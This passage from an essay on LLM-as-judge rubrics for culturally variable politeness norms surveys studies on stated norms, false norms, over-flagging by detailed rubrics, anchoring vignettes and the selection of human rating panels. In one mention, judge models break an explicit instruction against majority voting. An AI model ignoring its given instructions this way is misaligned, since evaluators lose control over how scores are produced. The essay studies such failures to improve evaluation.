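A narrow core of shared standards seems to handle the case best. It would forbid contempt, threats and rules that silence one group, and would otherwise let the office decide how juniors should word a correction. Its weakness is that a judge usually sees only one reply and can't tell from it whether the office punishes bluntness or who has to apologise, so the scenario has to supply these facts or the judge will guess them. Candour may need no local exception, because in any office the judge can ask whether the senior colleague will learn that the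 tables disagree.

### Writing the norm into the rubric

Once the company has chosen a standard, it should write down the behaviour it expects. For the local standard, the rubric might include: "In this office, people apologise when they correct a senior colleague. Treat the apology as ordinary courtesy." Evidence from Persian ritual politeness suggests that this helps, since a judge that was told the expected behaviour agreed with people 94% of the time.

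Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested it on a wider range of norms. They used a published guide to cultures to write 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries. In one, which resembles the weak report, a colleague in Thailand has presented a plan with several errors, and the documented norm is to point them out indirectly. Three models gave advice, and two judge models, which could see the documented norm, decided whether the advice matched it. The judges agreed with about 86% of 105 human labels. They approved 49% of the sample, compared with 59% for the human raters, so they were stricter even with the norm in front of them.

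The results for the models that gave advice are a warning to rubric writers. When the prompt named only the country, between 58% and 75% of the advice matched the real norm. Adding the correct norm to the prompt raised this to between 93% and 96%. Adding a false norm instead, such as that Thais generally criticise each other directly, lowered it to between 16% and 43%. Two of the three models abandoned the right advice in most of the cases where they had given it from the country's name alone. Attributing the false norm to a guide to local customs made the models even more likely to follow it.

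The study tested advice rather than scoring, but if judges treat a rubric the same way, they will follow a mistaken norm almost as closely as a correct one, so people from the office should check the wording. The rubric should also name the country. Outside the English-speaking countries, when a correct norm conflicted with a model's usual advice, the model followed the norm 61% to 67% of the time when the country wasn't named and 88% to 92% when it was.

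A rubric can also instruct the judge not to substitute its own beliefs: "Apply these conventions even if you disagree with them. Record any objection separately." The separate field lets the company see an objection without letting it change the score. Judges may not obey such an instruction, since several broke an explicit ban on majority voting when they answered without reasoning. The instruction also needs to specify a definite norm. Chen and colleagues told each judge to consider the culture and values of the country, and Claude Opus 4.6 still misapplied the standard in Urdu. Persona prompts have the same weakness, because they leave the judge to work out the norm. The company can check compliance by reversing the stated convention and seeing whether the scores reverse too.

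Scored examples are most useful where the judge is likely to go wrong. Showing the judge reply C with a 5 for respect, and a sentence explaining that the apology is customary, would help more than showing it an obvious insult with a 1. A few examples may not be enough, since judges in *Jury Duty* did not learn American taste from American ratings.

Training on thousands of examples has a larger effect. Arif and colleagues trained their models on about 6,000 scenarios, including many in which the right response was to correct a false norm. Afterwards, the models gave the right advice despite a false norm 85% to 93% of the time, but they followed true norms 5 to 7 percentage points less often. A judge with similar training might disregard mistakes in a rubric, but it would probably also disregard some correct instructions.

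### How a detailed rubric can flag too much

More detailed instructions don't always bring a judge closer to the chosen standard. Chen and colleagues had ten models label 4,750 answers on public issues, such as migration and religious freedom, as appropriate or inappropriate. A short prompt described the difference between consensus and pluralism. A detailed rubric listed seven checks for faults such as missing perspectives, false facts and insulting language. An answer that failed any check counted as inappropriate.

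The table shows the share of inappropriate answers that four of the judges missed and the share of appropriate answers they wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Missed, short prompt | Wrongly flagged, short prompt | Missed, detailed rubric | Wrongly flagged, detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 8% | 5% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 6% | 15% | 22% |
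| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 45% | 3% | 22% | 12% |

With the short prompt, all ten models missed inappropriate answers at a higher rate than they flagged appropriate ones. With the detailed rubric, six of the ten flagged appropriate answers at a higher rate than they missed inappropriate ones. Overall accuracy rose for every model, from 69–76% to 74–83%, but accuracy can hide over-flagging here because about 65% of the answers were inappropriate. A judge that flagged every answer would have been right 65% of the time.

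Chen and colleagues attribute the over-flagging to the rule that one failure is enough. A small calculation shows why this is plausible. If a judge wrongly fails an appropriate answer on each check 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the share of appropriate answers it flags is

1 − 0.95⁷ = 0.30

or 30%. An error rate of about 13% per check would produce GPT-5.2's 63%. The detailed rubric also split the task into steps and included examples of passes and failures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

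The effect also varied by language. The detailed rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy in Chinese from 57% to 79% but lowered it in Spanish from 83% to 68%. In Spanish, GPT-5.4 tended to fail answers that acknowledged a biased question before correcting it. Gemini 3 Flash made the opposite mistake in Japanese, where it passed answers that opened with "there is some merit to this view" when the question was discriminatory. The annotators considered that opening a failure in itself. The same phrase might be courteous in an ordinary disagreement between colleagues, so a kindness rubric would need to distinguish the two situations.

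A rubric for the weak report could easily create the same problem. If it listed seven ways to be unkind and failed a reply for any of them, reply A might fail just for not including thanks. The company could keep automatic failure for contempt and combine the other scores using published weights, as in the work on reweighting.

### Correcting scores with anchoring vignettes

Two judges can follow the same rubric and still use its scale differently. Survey respondents also use the same scale in different ways. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, cite Sen's observation that people in Kerala live the longest of any Indian state's residents but report the most illness, and that Americans report even more.

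Their solution is to have each respondent also rate a few short descriptions of imaginary people, called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings should show how people use the scale. For a question about how much say people have in government, one vignette describes Moses, who lacks clean water, can't vote and "suffers in silence". In the uncorrected ratings, Chinese respondents reported more say in government than Mexican respondents. Correcting for how respondents used the scale reversed this, which *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* attributes to the Chinese respondents' lower standards for what counted as having a say.

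*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009) describes a test with a more objective answer. Chinese respondents rated their own eyesight higher than Slovak respondents rated theirs, although an eye chart showed that the Slovaks saw better. Adjusting the ratings with vignettes again produced the right order.

The same method can compare how two judges rate kindness. In this invented example, both judges first rate three vignettes about a colleague who has found errors in a report, and then they rate replies A and B.

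| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low vignette: calls the author a fool in front of the team | 1 | 2 |
| Middle vignette: marks the errors and returns the report without comment | 3 | 4 |
| High vignette: explains the errors in private and offers to help | 5 | 5 |
| Reply A, raw score | 2 | 3 |
| Reply B, raw score | 4 | 4 |
| Reply A, corrected position | 3 | 3 |
| Reply B, corrected position | 5 | 4 |

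The corrected position is where a reply's rating falls among the judge's own ratings of the vignettes. With three vignettes, it can fall below all of them, level with one, between two neighbours or above all of them, which makes seven positions. In general, J vignettes give 2J + 1 positions.

After the correction, the judges agree about reply A. Both place it between the low and middle vignettes, at position 3, and their raw scores of 2 and 3 differ only because judge 2 is more generous. They disagree about reply B despite giving it the same raw score. Judge 1 considers it kinder than the middle vignette, and judge 2 considers it equally kind.

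The method assumes response consistency, which means that a judge uses the scale the same way for vignettes as for real replies. This assumption could fail if the vignettes are much shorter than the replies and the judge rewards length. The method also assumes vignette equivalence, which means that all raters see the same level of kindness in each vignette, even if they score that level differently.

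Equivalence is the harder assumption to meet for virtues. Suppose judge 2 gave the middle vignette a 4 because it applied a social norm of marking errors silently to save the author from embarrassment. The correction would treat that 4 as a generous use of the scale, and might make the judges appear to agree about reply A when they don't.

A vignette about open contempt is safer, because most communities interpret contempt similarly. But *Anchoring Vignettes* recommends spacing vignettes across the range of likely answers, since extreme ones add little information. Most replies from AI assistants fall in the middle of the scale, where communities are most likely to interpret a vignette differently. Vignettes therefore work better for correcting how harshly a judge rates than for deciding what kindness requires.

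One check on equivalence is whether raters from different groups rank the vignettes in the same order. Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, gives the example of an obese person whom people in a poor country might consider healthy and people in a rich country unhealthy. If one group ranks this person higher than the other does, equivalence has failed. But ranking the vignettes in the same order doesn't prove equivalence, because the groups can still see different distances between them. Equivalence can fail even within one country. *Slipping anchor* tested vignettes about mobility and cognitive functioning with data from older people in England, and rejected equivalence for both.

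A company that uses vignettes should have people from each community rate them before it corrects any judge's scores. It should also keep the vignettes out of the scored examples in the prompt, because a judge may repeat scores that appear in its prompt.

### Who supplies the human reference

How researchers select the human ratings used to check a judge can determine whose standard the judge has to meet. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* scores models against orderings of five responses, for example from most to least truthful. It kept an ordering only if more than 100 people had evaluated it and at least 95% had confirmed it. People saw the proposed order before confirming or correcting it, which may have increased agreement, as noted in the paper. Five responses can be arranged in 120 ways, so 95% agreement on one order suggests either that the cases were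 very clear or that the proposed order strongly influenced people.

This filter works for finding a shared core of judgements that nearly everyone accepts, but it works poorly for finding local standards because it removes the cases on which communities differ. Suppose half the respondents are Chinese and half are Canadian, and the two groups disagree about whether a modest denial is honest, though each is unanimous. At most 50% of respondents can confirm any ordering, so the filter removes the case. If all the respondents came from one of the two countries, that country's ordering would pass and might look universal.

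Chen and colleagues also removed some contested cases. Two native speakers labelled each answer and a third settled their differences, but the researchers replaced any answer whose labels could not be reconciled. They also checked the annotators against models, and considered a language's annotations satisfactory if the annotators rejected more than 95% of a set of answers that three models had unanimously rejected. If the annotators passed an answer that at least four of five models rejected, the researchers asked them to review it again. They did not do this for answers the annotators had rejected. The extra review may have caught real oversights, but it also pushed the human reference towards the models' judgements and towards rejection.

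Taubenfeld and colleagues kept the cases on which people disagreed. They had ten people choose between two actions in each of 2,262 scenarios, then compared the full distribution of choices with the models' advice. Where people were evenly divided, a single model's repeated answers still agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. The researchers could not have found this with a reference that contained only cases on which people agreed.

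The study had 550 raters, and American and English raters gave about 93% of the ratings. Raters of other nationalities showed similar average support for traits such as empathy and assertiveness, but this is weak evidence that the results apply elsewhere. The study combined all the other nationalities into one small group, and two groups can favour assertiveness equally often but in different scenarios.

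Small panels can also make a contested case look settled. If a population is split 60 to 40, ten randomly chosen people will reach at least 80% agreement about 18% of the time. The company could reduce this risk by recruiting more raters for the cases it cares about most. For the office where juniors apologise to seniors, it should also recruit from both ranks and report their ratings separately, since a panel of senior staff might well approve of an apology they seldom have to make.
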